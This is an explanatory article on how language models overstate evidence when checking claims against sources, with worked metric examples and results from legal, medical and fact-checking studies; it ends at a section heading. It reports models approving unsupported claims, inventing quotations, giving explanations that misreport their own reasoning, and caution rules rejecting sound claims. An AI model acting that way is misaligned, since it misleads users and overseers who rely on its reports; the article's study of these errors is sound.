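# Overstated evidence in language-model judgements: how accurate models can still claim support that is not there

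## What does it mean to overstate the evidence?

A language model overstates the evidence when it claims more support for a statement than the source gives. Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are programs that have learned from very large amounts of text to produce text in reply to what a person types. People first used them mainly to write, and now also use them to check whether statements match their sources. A lawyer might ask whether a court decision backs the sentence that cites it, or a doctor might ask whether an answer about heart medicine agrees with the official guideline.

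The best-known examples come from the courts. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that since late 2022, judges have sanctioned lawyers and people representing themselves for filings that cite decisions that do not exist or do not support the point at issue. One public tracker lists 2,203 court matters involving AI "hallucinations", the usual word for fluent text without a factual basis, and 1,264 of those date from 2026. A database search can show that a decision does not exist, but someone has to read a real decision to find out whether it supports the sentence citing it.

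Suppose researchers give a new drug to 20 people with migraine and a placebo to 20 others. After eight weeks, the drug group rates their pain lower, on average, than the placebo group. The researchers publish a short report, which contains nothing about cures or how often attacks occurred. Someone then asks a model to check the claim "this drug cures migraine" against the report.

### Truth and support

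Whether a claim about the drug is true is a separate question from whether the report supports it. Suppose a later trial with 4,000 patients shows that the drug prevents migraine attacks. The claim "this drug prevents migraine attacks" is then true, but the 40-patient report still does not support it, because nobody counted attacks in the smaller trial. Or suppose the lower pain scores in the report were luck and the drug does nothing. Then the claim "the drug reduces migraine pain" is false, although the report supports it.

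Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, test whether a source supports a claim by putting "according to" and the source in front of the claim and asking whether an ordinary listener would agree with the whole sentence. "According to this report, the drug cures migraine" fails this test. The researchers leave the quality of the source to other measures. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (do Rosario and Atef, 2026) applies the same rule to software that checks AI answers against retrieved documents. A true claim counts as unsupported if the document does not bear it out.

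Models sometimes call a true claim supported when the source does not state it. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, tested seven models on 3,396 short claims about decisions of New York's highest court, then read the 27 claims that at least six models had got wrong. They repeatedly found claims that were legally correct but absent from the decision. One claim described an appeal over "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident", but the decision mentions only a violation of section 600(2)(a) of the Vehicle and Traffic Law. That section covers leaving the scene of such an accident, so the claim is true. Demir and Canbaz conclude that the models drew on legal knowledge from their training when they called it supported.

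### Supported, refuted and not stated

Most checks of this sort end in one of three support verdicts: *supported* if the source gives enough to accept the claim, *refuted* if it contradicts the claim, and *not stated* if it does neither. For "this drug cures migraine", the right verdict on the 40-patient report is "not stated". If the researchers had also reported that every patient on the drug still had attacks in the final week, the report would refute the claim. The scheme goes back to research on textual entailment, the task of deciding whether a reader can infer one text from another. FraCaS, a test suite from the mid-1990s, used the answers yes, no and don't know (described in Poliak, 2020, *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation*). *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) brought a similar set to fact-checking, with 185,445 claims that people labelled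 against Wikipedia.

Whether a claim counts as "supported" or "not stated" depends on how much a reader may add to the source. *The Third PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge* (Giampiccolo, Magnini and colleagues, 2007) let systems assume common knowledge, such as that a prime minister is a citizen of the country, and accepted inferences that were very probable but not certain. Even so, a news item in which a digital rights group asks the Italian government to investigate Sony did not support "Italy's government investigates Sony". Thorne and colleagues were stricter, advising their annotators to mark "Shakira is Canadian" as lacking information even against a sentence calling Shakira a Colombian singer, because a person can hold two citizenships and the annotators were not to use their own knowledge of the world.

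The traffic accident claim is hard to judge for this reason. A New York lawyer who knows section 600 might well think the decision supports it, which is defensible under the looser rule but not under the strict one. So whether a verdict overstates the evidence depends partly on a convention about background knowledge, and a test with a stricter convention than its users have will count some reasonable inferences as errors. People also disagree about borderline cases. Giampiccolo and colleagues discarded 19.2 per cent of their test pairs because annotators could not agree, generally where the claim was more specific than the text or stated as fact what the text gave as someone's opinion.

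### Three overstatements and their opposite

Tests compare a model's verdict with a *reference label*, which is the verdict treated as correct. Usually, either experts chose the label or the test's designers wrote the claim to fit it. *False support* is a verdict of "supported" when the reference label is "refuted" or "not stated". For example, a model that answers "supported" to "this drug cures migraine" when the label is "not stated" has made this error, even if it writes nothing else.

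*False attribution* is a statement that a source contains words, data or findings that it does not contain. An example is "The report found that 18 of the 20 patients had no further attacks", if the report gave no such figure. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, reproduces an example from a real court filing. The filing gives the correct reference for a real decision, *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, but attributes to it a quotation about a lawyer's "nondelegable" duty to supervise that does not appear in the opinion. The quotation is harder to suspect because its gist fits general principles from the same series of decisions.

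*Overrated strength* means that the source gives a claim some support but the model rates that support too high. The model can do this without inventing anything, as when it calls the 40-patient trial conclusive proof that the drug eases pain. A real example comes from medical guidelines, which grade their own advice. In European cardiology guidelines, Class I is for treatments that are recommended and Class IIa is for treatments that doctors should consider. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) describes a blind expert review of 100 claims that an automatic checker had accepted. Five were wrong, and one of these had promoted a Class IIa recommendation to Class I. The reviewers found no fabricated clinical content in any of the 100 claims.

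Wording can also make evidence seem stronger than it is. Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's NotebookLM questions about the legal fight over TikTok, along with up to 300 documents on the subject. The tools presented a senator's opinion from a hearing as an uncontested statement about the app's dangers. They also described documents as "written for a general audience" when nothing in the text indicated an audience. A writer can also overstate a case by leaving things out. *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?* (2026) points to reports that cite real books and quote them correctly but omit the material that counts against their reading.

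*Missed support* is the opposite error, in which the model rejects a claim that the source supports or withholds a verdict on it. For example, a model might answer "not stated" when asked whether patients on the drug had less pain, because the report says "lower pain scores" instead of "less pain".

One answer can contain all three overstatements: "Supported. The trial is conclusive proof that the drug cures migraine, since 18 of 20 patients never had another attack." Each can also occur on its own. For example, a model may correctly judge that the report supports "less pain" but justify the verdict by attributing to the researchers a sentence they never wrote.

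There is some evidence that related errors vary independently. In *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?*, Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues (2026) scored models' paragraphs on 2,500 scientific concepts for claims the literature does not support, overclaiming and bad citations. Across the six models with complete scores, most correlations between these measures were near zero. However, the measures match the errors defined above only loosely, because the prompts gave the models no source to read and the researchers measured overclaiming indirectly, through assertive wording and the probabilities the models assigned to their own words.

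### Errors that look similar

A model can make a factual error without referring to any source. If it writes that migraine affects one person in a thousand, it is wrong about how common migraine is, but it has not misjudged a document.

Poor calibration is a mismatch between how confident a model sounds and how often it is right. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) shows how much that confidence can vary with the way it is measured. In situations that called for uncertainty, the model expressed certainty 14 per cent of the time when it answered in words, 27 per cent when it was tested on whether it would abstain, and 80 per cent when it had to give a number. This confidence concerns the model's own answer, whereas strength of evidence concerns the source. If a model gives every verdict with 70 per cent confidence and is right on exactly 70 per cent of them, it is perfectly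 calibrated, even if all its mistakes are false support. A model could also be very confident that a trial is "weak evidence" and be correct.

An explanation may also misreport how the model reached its answer. Suppose a model returns "supported" for "less pain" with the explanation that it relied on the pain scores, when its verdict actually depended on the drug's name, which was familiar from training. The verdict is right, and the pain scores are in the report. The false statement is about the model, so readers can't detect it by checking the report, as they could with a false attribution.

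### Why the direction of an error matters

If the model answers "supported", the editor who asked about the migraine drug moves on to the next claim, and nothing later in the process prompts a second look. If it answers "not stated", the editor goes back to the report, which contains the lower pain scores. Missed support therefore takes some extra time but has a chance of being corrected. On automated checking, Do Rosario and Atef similarly argue that refusing a sound claim leads to a retry or a cautious note to the user, while passing an unsupported one sends it out as approved. An accuracy score counts both errors equally. The two systems they compared came within a point of each other on the standard accuracy measure, yet one passed 23 per cent of the unsupported claims and the other 14 per cent.

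Models can make most of their errors in one direction. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested models on whether they could tell if their own answers to questions about medical images were correct, rather than whether the evidence supported them. The odds of a mistaken check were 56 times higher when the answer was wrong than when it was right, so the models erred mostly by approving wrong answers.

A false "supported" does more harm when people don't check the source, and mostly they seem not to. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. For every system, the students hovered over or clicked on fewer than a quarter of the references, yet they rated their satisfaction with most systems above four out of five. Twelve students is a very small sample, but Pew Research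 Center found the same habit in the March 2025 browsing records of 900 American adults, who very rarely clicked on the sources cited in Google's AI summaries.

In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people who saw a model's explanation beside an answer relied on the answer more, and caught fewer of the AI's errors, than people who had only the document. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), participants checked articles about data with help from an automatic tool. On sound claims, the tool's verdicts matched the researchers' in 44 of 45 cases, and the participants' matched in 42. On misleading claims, the tool's verdicts matched in 12 of 29 cases and the participants' in 15, and most of the remaining verdicts called the claim verified. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), participants who checked citations trusted the answers less, though they may have checked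 because they already distrusted the answers.

Missing support that is there can also do harm. It is worse than overstating the evidence when nobody rechecks the rejected claim, especially if that claim is a warning. Suppose the migraine report records that three patients on the drug fainted, and a model screening the patient leaflet removes the sentence about fainting as "not stated". Patients who read the leaflet would have no reason to check the report.

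Wrongly rejecting a claim also does harm in public fact-checking. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023) describes an experiment in which a model correctly identified 90 per cent of false political headlines. Its fact-checks still did not make participants significantly better at telling true headlines from false ones, and they believed true headlines less when the model had labelled them false.

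When nearly all the claims are sound, a checker that withholds support too readily also raises far more false alarms than useful ones, and Verma notes that the extra work falls on human reviewers. Rules meant to enforce caution can also make more right verdicts wrong than wrong verdicts right. In one set of tests in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), such rules changed 24 verdicts to "not enough information". Ten of those verdicts had been right, five had been wrong and were corrected, and the other nine were wrong both before and after the change.

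Automatic checkers often make mistakes because they are too literal. *Peerify* (2026), which builds a test from claims in peer reviews of scientific papers, examined 150 mistakes by five checkers. In 83 of them, the checker found the right passage but did not label the claim as supported, because the passage did not repeat a small detail word for word, such as an exact count or a pointer to an appendix.

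## How are these errors measured apart from accuracy?

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the reference label, so it does not distinguish false support from missed support. To see which error a model tends to make, researchers count the two separately and divide each count by something other than the total number of claims. Much of the confusion about these measures comes from the choice of denominator.

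In a hypothetical test, two models check the same 1,000 claims against their sources. According to the reference labels, 800 of the claims are supported and 200 are not. To keep the arithmetic simple, each model answers only "supported" or "unsupported", with "unsupported" covering both "refuted" and "not stated".

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Supported claims that the model approves | 795 | 720 |
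| Supported claims that it rejects (missed support) | 5 | 80 |
| Unsupported claims that it approves (false support) | 45 | 20 |
| Unsupported claims that it rejects | 155 | 180 |

### The same errors over different totals

| Measure | Formula | Question it answers | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | right verdicts ÷ all verdicts | How often is the model right? | 95% | 90% |
| False-support rate | false support ÷ unsupported claims | If a claim lacks support, how likely is the model to approve it? | 22.5% | 10% |
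| False-support share of errors | false support ÷ wrong verdicts | When the model is wrong, how often has it approved too much? | 90% | 20% |
| Chance that a "supported" verdict is false | false support ÷ "supported" verdicts | If the model answers "supported", how likely is that to be wrong? | 5.4% | 2.7% |

Model A is more accurate but worse on the other three measures. The last figure is the relevant one for an editor who has just read the verdict "supported", while a publisher choosing a model to catch bad citations should look at the false-support rate.

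The false-support share helps to diagnose a model but is a poor guide to risk. B has a low share mainly because it rejects so many sound claims. If its developers fixed 75 of its 80 missed-support errors and changed nothing else, its share would rise from 20 to 80 per cent, although it would still approve the same 20 unsupported claims. A better model may therefore have a higher false-support share only because it makes fewer missed-support errors.

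In tests with three labels, a model can also confuse "refuted" with "not stated". This is neither false support nor missed support, so anyone reporting the share has to say whether it counts as an error. The false-support rate also combines two kinds of unsupported claim that a model may handle differently, so Demir and Canbaz report it for each kind as well as overall. Suppose 100 of the 200 unsupported claims are refuted and 100 are not stated, and A approves 5 of the refuted claims and 40 of the not-stated ones. At the same rates, in a test with 40 refuted and 160 not-stated claims, A would approve 66 of the 200, and its overall rate would rise from 22.5 to 33 per cent.

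### When fewer of the claims are sound

If the sources instead support only 200 of the 1,000 claims, and each model keeps its error rates on supported and unsupported claims, A approves 180 of the 800 unsupported claims (22.5 per cent) and rejects about one supported claim. B approves 80 unsupported claims and rejects 20 supported ones.

| Measure | A, 800 supported | A, 200 supported | B, 800 supported | B, 200 supported |
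|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95% | 82% | 90% | 90% |
| False-support rate | 22.5% | 22.5% | 10% | 10% |
| False-support share of errors | 90% | 99% | 20% | 80% |
| Chance that a "supported" verdict is false | 5.4% | 48% | 2.7% | 31% |

Neither model has changed, yet A has gone from the more accurate of the two to the less accurate. The switch happens when about 57 per cent of the claims are supported. B's accuracy stays put because it gets 10 per cent of each kind of claim wrong. The chance that a "supported" verdict is false changes most. If π is the base rate, F the false-support rate and H the share of supported claims that the model approves, that chance is

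$$\frac{(1-\pi)F}{(1-\pi)F + \pi H}$$

Tests and real work often have very different proportions of supported claims. Lawyers overwhelmingly cite decisions that support their point, as Demir and Canbaz note, so the two researchers generated unsupported claims until supported ones made up only a quarter of their test. Accuracy on such a test is a poor guide to accuracy on real briefs. The false-support rate is a better guide, provided the unsupported claims in the briefs are about as hard to spot as those in the test.

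Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) argue on these grounds in *Balanced Accuracy* against choosing a checking model by its accuracy. In one of their cases, 8.3 per cent of 1,000 items broke a rule. A model that caught 57 per cent of the violations had higher accuracy than one that caught 76 per cent, because it raised fewer false alarms on the much larger group of harmless items. They recommend balanced accuracy, the average of a model's success rates on the two kinds of item. It is 88 per cent for A and 90 per cent for B, whatever the base rate. But balanced accuracy doesn't show the direction of the errors. A score of 90 per cent could mean 10 per cent false support and 10 per cent missed support, or 20 per cent false support and no missed support.

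The false-support share can also be calculated so that it does not depend on the base rate. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, divide the false-support rate by the sum of the two error rates. A's rates are 22.5 per cent for false support and 0.6 per cent for missed support, so its share is 97 per cent. B's rates are equal, so its share is 50 per cent.

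### Telling claims apart and approving them readily

A model can approve unsupported claims because it cannot tell them from supported ones, or because it answers "supported" on little evidence. Signal detection theory separates these two causes. It treats the model as if it scored each claim on how well supported it looks. Supported claims score higher on average, but the two groups' scores overlap, and the model answers "supported" whenever the score passes a threshold.

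The distance between the averages of the two groups, in standard deviations, is d′ ("d-prime"). A larger d′ means the model separates the groups better. The threshold's position is c, which is zero midway between the two averages and negative if the model approves more readily than that. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) gives the standard formulas, here with H and F as above:

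$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad\qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(F)\,]$$

The function z converts a share into a number of standard deviations, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.9) is about 1.28. Model A approves 795 of 800 supported claims, which gives z(H) = 2.498, and 45 of 200 unsupported ones, which gives z(F) = −0.755, so its d′ is 3.25 and its c is −0.87. For model B, z(H) is 1.282 and z(F) is −1.282, so d′ is 2.56 and c is 0.

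On this account, A distinguishes supported from unsupported claims better than B but has a lower threshold for approval. If A's threshold were raised until it approved only 20 unsupported claims, as B does, it would miss about 19 supported claims, while B misses 80. A therefore needs a stricter threshold, while B needs to get better at distinguishing the two kinds of claim. Balanced accuracy ranks B first because it scores each model at its present threshold, whereas d′ estimates how well a model can separate the claims whatever its threshold.

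That estimate assumes that scores spread equally widely in both groups. Researchers can test this by moving the threshold and plotting z(H) against z(F). Equal spreads give a straight line with a slope of 1. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) tested three small models on trivia questions, using the probability each model gave its own answer as the score. The slopes were below 1 in all 42 conditions. The comparison between A and B would still hold if both models had the same slope below 1, because their shared slope would have to be about 2.3 for them to separate claims equally well.

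Comparisons of real models can be less secure, because the ranking can depend on the measure. Using a version of d′ that allows for unequal spreads, Cacioli concludes that Mistral-7B distinguishes right answers from wrong ones better than Llama-3-8B, with scores of 1.97 and 1.39. But on the same data, Llama scores higher than Mistral, 0.77 to 0.71, on a measure that makes no assumption about how the scores are distributed. Cacioli also warns that Mistral's 1.97 depends on how the analysis groups the scores, and that another grouping gives 1.45 to 1.59.

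Very low error counts also cause problems. If A had missed no supported claims, z(H) would be infinite. The usual remedy is to add half an error and half a success to each group before calculating.

The threshold also depends on both the model and its instructions. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked models whether a person or an AI had written various German texts, and told them what share came from each. An ideal judge would shift its answers by a set amount when that share changes. Models with only their initial training shifted too little, and most of those trained further as assistants shifted too much. A value of c measured with one prompt may therefore not hold for another.

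### Invented quotations

The rate of false attribution is the number of verdicts that contain one, divided by the number of verdicts examined. Suppose 30 of A's 45 false-support verdicts quote text that is not in the source, and that none of its other verdicts do. The rate could then be any of the following:

| 30 verdicts with invented quotations, out of | Rate | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
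| 45 false-support verdicts | 67% | When the model wrongly approves a claim, how often does it invent a quotation? |
| 50 wrong verdicts | 60% | How often does a mistake of any kind come with one? |
| 200 unsupported claims | 15% | How often does an unsupported claim get through with one? |
| 840 "supported" verdicts | 3.6% | How often will a reader of "supported" meet one? |
| 1,000 claims | 3% | How common are they in the whole job? |

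Researchers who check only the wrong verdicts for invented quotations can calculate the first two rates. To calculate the last two, they would also need to check the correct verdicts, which may contain invented quotations too.

A model's rate of wrong answers depends on whether it is calculated over all attempts or only those in which the model answered. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) had six models search folders of financial documents for answers and counted the wrong answers each gave before its search budget ran out. When the evidence was buried among irrelevant files, Anthropic's Fable 5 gave wrong answers in 5.7 per cent of all its attempts. But it used up its budget in 55 per cent of attempts, and 13 per cent of the answers it gave in the rest were wrong.

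### Grades that are too high

Where the reference is a grade of strength instead of a yes or no, the simplest measure is the mean signed error, which shows whether the model's grades are too high or too low on average:

$$\text{mean signed error} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (m_i - r_i)$$

Here m is the model's grade for a claim, r the reference grade and n the number of claims. Suppose model A correctly called 100 claims supported, and experts graded the support from 1 (weak) to 4 (conclusive). If A's grade is one step too high for 40 claims, one step too low for 10 and right for 50, its mean signed error is +0.3. If its grade were one step too high for 25 claims and one step too low for 25, the mean signed error would be 0, although just as many grades would be wrong. It therefore helps to report the share of overrated claims as well.

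On a scale from 1 to 4, a model cannot overrate evidence that deserves a 4 or underrate evidence that deserves a 1, so a test made up mostly of weak evidence will produce a positive signed error even from a model that grades at random. Where evidence has a numerical weight, researchers can also fit a slope to see whether the model's ratings rise too steeply with that weight.

### Confidence on wrong verdicts

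A model's average stated confidence on its wrong verdicts shows how sure it sounds when it is mistaken. This figure should be compared with the average for its right verdicts. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) reports both for LLaMA3. The model's confidence was 23.8 points higher on right answers than on wrong ones in English, but only 6.3 points higher on average in the other languages tested, so its confidence was much less useful for spotting errors outside English.

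Some researchers instead count confident errors, which requires a confidence cut-off and a total to divide by. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) sets the cut-off at 80 out of 100 and divides by all answers. By this measure, 67.9 per cent of the factual answers from an on-device Apple model were confidently wrong. The model's confidence stayed close to its average of 98.8, so this figure mostly measures how often it was wrong.

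Calibration is the more common test. The standard measure, expected calibration error, sorts answers into groups by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\,\bigr|$$

If A gives 95 per cent confidence for every verdict, its calibration error is zero because its overall accuracy is also 95 per cent. Yet it is right on only 77.5 per cent of the unsupported claims. *CALIBER* (2026) points out that a model that always gives its average accuracy as its confidence can look well calibrated, even though its confidence doesn't help identify which answers are wrong. If the proportions of supported and unsupported claims were swapped, A would be right 82 per cent of the time, and its stated confidence would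 be 13 points too high.

Researchers often also test whether right answers tend to get higher confidence than wrong ones, but a model can pass that test without examining its answers. In a simulation in *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026), a method that rated only the difficulty of each question scored well on both this test and calibration.

Calibration also covers only the verdict. If A had invented a quotation to go with 100 of its correct "supported" verdicts, its calibration error would still be zero, because those verdicts would still be right. Calibration doesn't cover the wording of the answer either. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) describes a model that reports 70 per cent confidence on 50 questions and gets exactly 35 right, but phrases every reply as "The answer is X". The model's confidence matches its accuracy, but a reader who sees only the replies can't tell that it was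 unsure.

### A ratio of confidence to evidence

To capture what calibration leaves out, DeVilling proposes dividing how strongly an answer asserts something by how well the evidence supports it:

$$\Phi = \frac{E[\text{confidence}]}{E[\text{evidence support}]}$$

E stands for the expected (average) value. A ratio near 1 means that the wording fits the evidence, one well above 1 means overstatement, and one well below 1 means too much hedging. DeVilling suggests measuring confidence by whether an answer contains hedging words, and evidence by how far the answer overlaps with reliable documents or how probable it is given trusted texts. These measures are all rough. DeVilling concedes that overlap depends on the quality of the document collection, and that probability reflects what a model has trained on more than what anyone has good reason to believe. DeVilling calls the ratio "regulative,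 not immediately deployable" and does not test it on any data.

Better stand-ins would not fix the formula, because it divides one average by another, so overstatement on some claims can cancel understatement on others. If each "supported" verdict in the 1,000-claim test counts as full confidence and each supported claim counts as full evidence, model A scores 840 ÷ 800, or 1.05. That is close to the ideal of 1, despite 45 false approvals. A model with 100 false approvals and 100 false rejections would score exactly 1.

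Calculating the ratio for each claim would prevent this, but it would mean dividing by zero whenever the source offers no support, which is the most important case. DeVilling is right to compare confidence with evidence, but the ratio is a poor way to do it. Subtracting the evidence from the confidence, as the signed error does, avoids dividing by zero, though both must be on the same scale.

### Few errors to count

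The more accurate a model is, the fewer errors there are to study. Suppose a third model makes only 20 errors on the 1,000 claims, and 18 of them are false support. Its false-support share is 90 per cent, but the usual formula for a 95 per cent confidence interval gives a range of 77 to 103 per cent, and the upper end is impossible. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a standard correction for such cases, which in its simplest form adds two successes and two failures before calculating. The 18 out of 20 become 20 out of 24:

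$$0.833 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.833 \times 0.167}{24}} = 0.833 \pm 0.149$$

The interval runs from 68 to 98 per cent. For a model with 14 false-support errors out of 20, it would run from 48 to 86 per cent, so the test could not reliably rank the two models. The false-support rate can be estimated more precisely because it is based on 200 claims. Eighteen out of 200 is 9 per cent, with an interval of about 6 to 14 per cent.

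These intervals assume that the errors are independent. They may not be if many claims come from the same document. Demir and Canbaz's claims, for instance, all come from 85 court decisions, and one confusing decision could cause several errors.

### Disputed reference labels

When a model disagrees with a reference label, the label may be wrong. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) collected 1,749 examples from 14 fact-checking tests and had four models judge them. They then re-read 344 examples where a model had disagreed with the label and given reasons that three further model judges accepted. The label was wrong in 117 of these and debatable in 159, and the model was clearly wrong in the other 68.

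The researchers picked those 344 because the models' reasoning looked sound, so bad labels must make up a smaller share of all errors. The corrections still changed the ranking of models, with MiniCheck, a small model built for fact-checking, falling from second place to fifth. The clean-up reduced the number of examples labelled as unsupported from 869 to 693, while the number labelled as supported rose slightly, from 872 to 897. Some judgements that had looked like false claims of support were therefore sound or a matter of opinion.

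In the worked example, if experts decided that the sources do support 15 of the 45 claims that A was marked wrong for approving, A's false-support rate would fall from 22.5 per cent to 16 per cent. But rechecking only the disagreements favours the model, because it misses cases where the model and the label are both wrong.

Labels also depend on how researchers combine the judgements of several people. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, had three annotators label each of 1,913 claims that models had made in answer to questions in Japanese. If one annotator found supporting evidence and two found too little to decide, the researchers labelled the claim "supported", reasoning that the first annotator could point to a specific passage. Under a majority vote, the label would have been "not enough information", and a model's answer of "supported"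 would have counted as false support. Because the answers to 46 per cent of the questions can change over time, Niwa and colleagues also tied each label to a stated date.

### Models as judges

Reading thousands of verdicts by hand is expensive, so researchers often have another model do it, and that model makes its own errors. Suppose model A estimates what share of a chatbot's claims have support. If the true share is 80 per cent, A will report 84 per cent, and if it is 20 per cent, A will report 38 per cent. A will overestimate the share whenever the true figure is below 97 per cent.

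If people have labelled a sample of the same claims, researchers can estimate the judge's error rates and correct for them. Lee and colleagues recommend a formula from 1978 by Rogan and Gladen:

$$\text{corrected share} = \frac{\text{reported share} - F}{H - F}$$

For A this gives (0.84 − 0.225) ÷ (0.994 − 0.225), the true 80 per cent. The smaller the difference between H and F, the more the correction magnifies any error in estimating them. That difference can be small. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), models judging feedback on high-school programming exercises recognised over 96 per cent of the valid feedback but less than 25 per cent of the invalid feedback. If half of the feedback were valid, such a judge would pass at least 85 per cent of all the feedback.

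Asking the same judge several times helps very little. Zhang and Martinez put each question to seven models ten times. On the part of their test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the ten replies carried only as much information as one or two independent ones, because a model that misjudged an item once usually misjudged it again. A panel may not do much better. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), the votes of panels of Qwen3 models had correlations of 0.94 or more.

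Correction can also go wrong when researchers compare two models, because a judge may be harsher with one than with the other. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had Mistral Large mark two models' answers to biology questions. The difference between H and F was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's. In one comparison, correcting both models with error rates estimated from only one of them made the better model look clearly worse. Fiedler therefore recommends checking the judge against human labels for each model separately before using one correction for both.

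## How often do models find support where a source gives none?

Models regularly approve claims that a source does not support, even when they are given the whole source. The most detailed figures come from Demir and Canbaz's PARCEL test, in which seven models each read a full court decision and judged a short claim about it. The models marked between 3 and 19 per cent of the unsupported claims as supported, and most did much worse when the decision did not address a claim than when it contradicted the claim.

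### Contradiction and silence in court decisions

When lawyers cite a decision, they often add a note in brackets explaining why it matters. A note might say, for example, that the court counted a terroristic threat among the offences that qualify for bail. Demir and Canbaz used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to extract more than 700 of these notes from 85 briefs filed with New York's highest court. They discarded direct quotations and simple factual summaries, and kept 180 notes as examples of the style. A model then wrote up to ten accurate notes for each of 85 decisions from 2024 and 2025, producing 849 supported claims.

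To produce unsupported claims, the model altered the supported ones. It had the full decision to work from, so the new versions kept to the subject and the judge's vocabulary. Four kinds of alteration contradict the decision, and three add something the decision does not mention:

| Alteration | Right verdict | Share judged correctly (average of seven models) |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces a name or statute with another from the same decision | Refuted | 91% |
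| Reverses the outcome, such as "affirmed" to "reversed" | Refuted | 96% |
| Changes a condition, such as "admissible if" to "admissible regardless of" | Refuted | 97% |
| Attributes the majority's ruling to a dissenting judge, or the reverse | Refuted | 86% |
| Brings in a relevant earlier case that the decision does not cite | Not stated | 72% |
| Adds a plausible detail, such as the length of a sentence | Not stated | 81% |
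| Reports that the court declined to address an argument that never came up | Not stated | 80% |

The models were good at spotting a reversed outcome or a changed condition. They had more trouble keeping track of which judge had said what, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, each got only 77 per cent of those claims right. Uncited cases had the lowest average accuracy, in large part because Llama 3.3 judged only 24 per cent of them correctly. Without Llama, the averages for the three kinds of not-stated claim are about 83, 89 and 84 per cent.

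Demir and Canbaz call the false-support rate the False Entailment Rate. It varied widely between models:

| Model | Accuracy | False-support rate, all unsupported claims | Refuted claims | Not-stated claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% | 3.5% | 3.4% | 3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 95% | 4.4% | 2.4% | 8.3% |
| GLM-4.7 | 94% | 4.0% | 1.2% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 93% | 6.2% | 3.0% | 12.6% |
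| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 10.0% | 9.1% | 11.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 90% | 9.0% | 6.7% | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81% | 19.2% | 4.4% | 48.8% |

Together, the seven models judged 15.4 per cent of the not-stated claims "supported", compared with 4.3 per cent of the refuted ones. Llama accounts for much of this gap too. Leaving it out lowers the first figure to 9.9 per cent and hardly changes the second. For Gemini 3 Flash, the best model, the two rates are almost the same.

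The models rarely made the opposite error, rejecting 2.2 per cent of the supported claims. They also underused the verdict "not stated". They wrongly gave it to 0.2 per cent of the supported claims and 1.4 per cent of the refuted ones, but called 20.8 per cent of the not-stated claims either supported or refuted.

These figures depend on labels based on the instruction used to generate each claim. If the generating model didn't follow its instruction, a model that read the decision correctly would be marked wrong. Gemini 3 Flash may also have had an advantage, because Demir and Canbaz used it to extract the lawyers' notes. It may also have written the claims, which they attribute only to "the model".

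Some of the false support seems to come from models using legal knowledge from outside the text, as in the traffic accident case described earlier. This explanation is based on the 27 claims, under 1 per cent of the test, that at least six models got wrong. Most errors were shared by fewer models. At least three models misjudged 290 of the 3,396 claims, but only eight claims were misjudged by all seven.

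### Silence in other sources

Models also accept unsupported claims that were not designed to mislead them, unlike PARCEL's artificial ones. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examined numbers in papers written by AI research agents. Human annotators decided which of 211 claims they could trace to the evidence, and a language model then judged the same claims from the same evidence. The model recognised 95 per cent of the traceable claims but also accepted 19 of the 53 untraceable ones (36 per cent). With so few claims, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 24 to 49 per cent. Disputed labels are unlikely to explain the model's errors, because the annotators agreed almost perfectly on which claims were traceable.

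All 19 were among the 47 claims tied to the wrong source. Such a claim can be hard to reject because the number itself may be real.

Sometimes the step that turns a model's scores into a verdict causes the error. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) tested a model trained specifically for textual entailment on 1,025 clinical claims labelled "not enough evidence". The system wrongly called 447 of them (44 per cent) supported and 531 contradicted. For most of these 978 claims, the model had assigned over 90 per cent of its probability to "neutral", but the program compared only the probabilities of support and contradiction. In one case, "neutral" had 97 per cent, and the verdict was "supported" because support narrowly outweighed contradiction in the remaining 3 per cent. Three general-purpose language models judged that claim correctly.

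### Taking a side when the evidence is mixed

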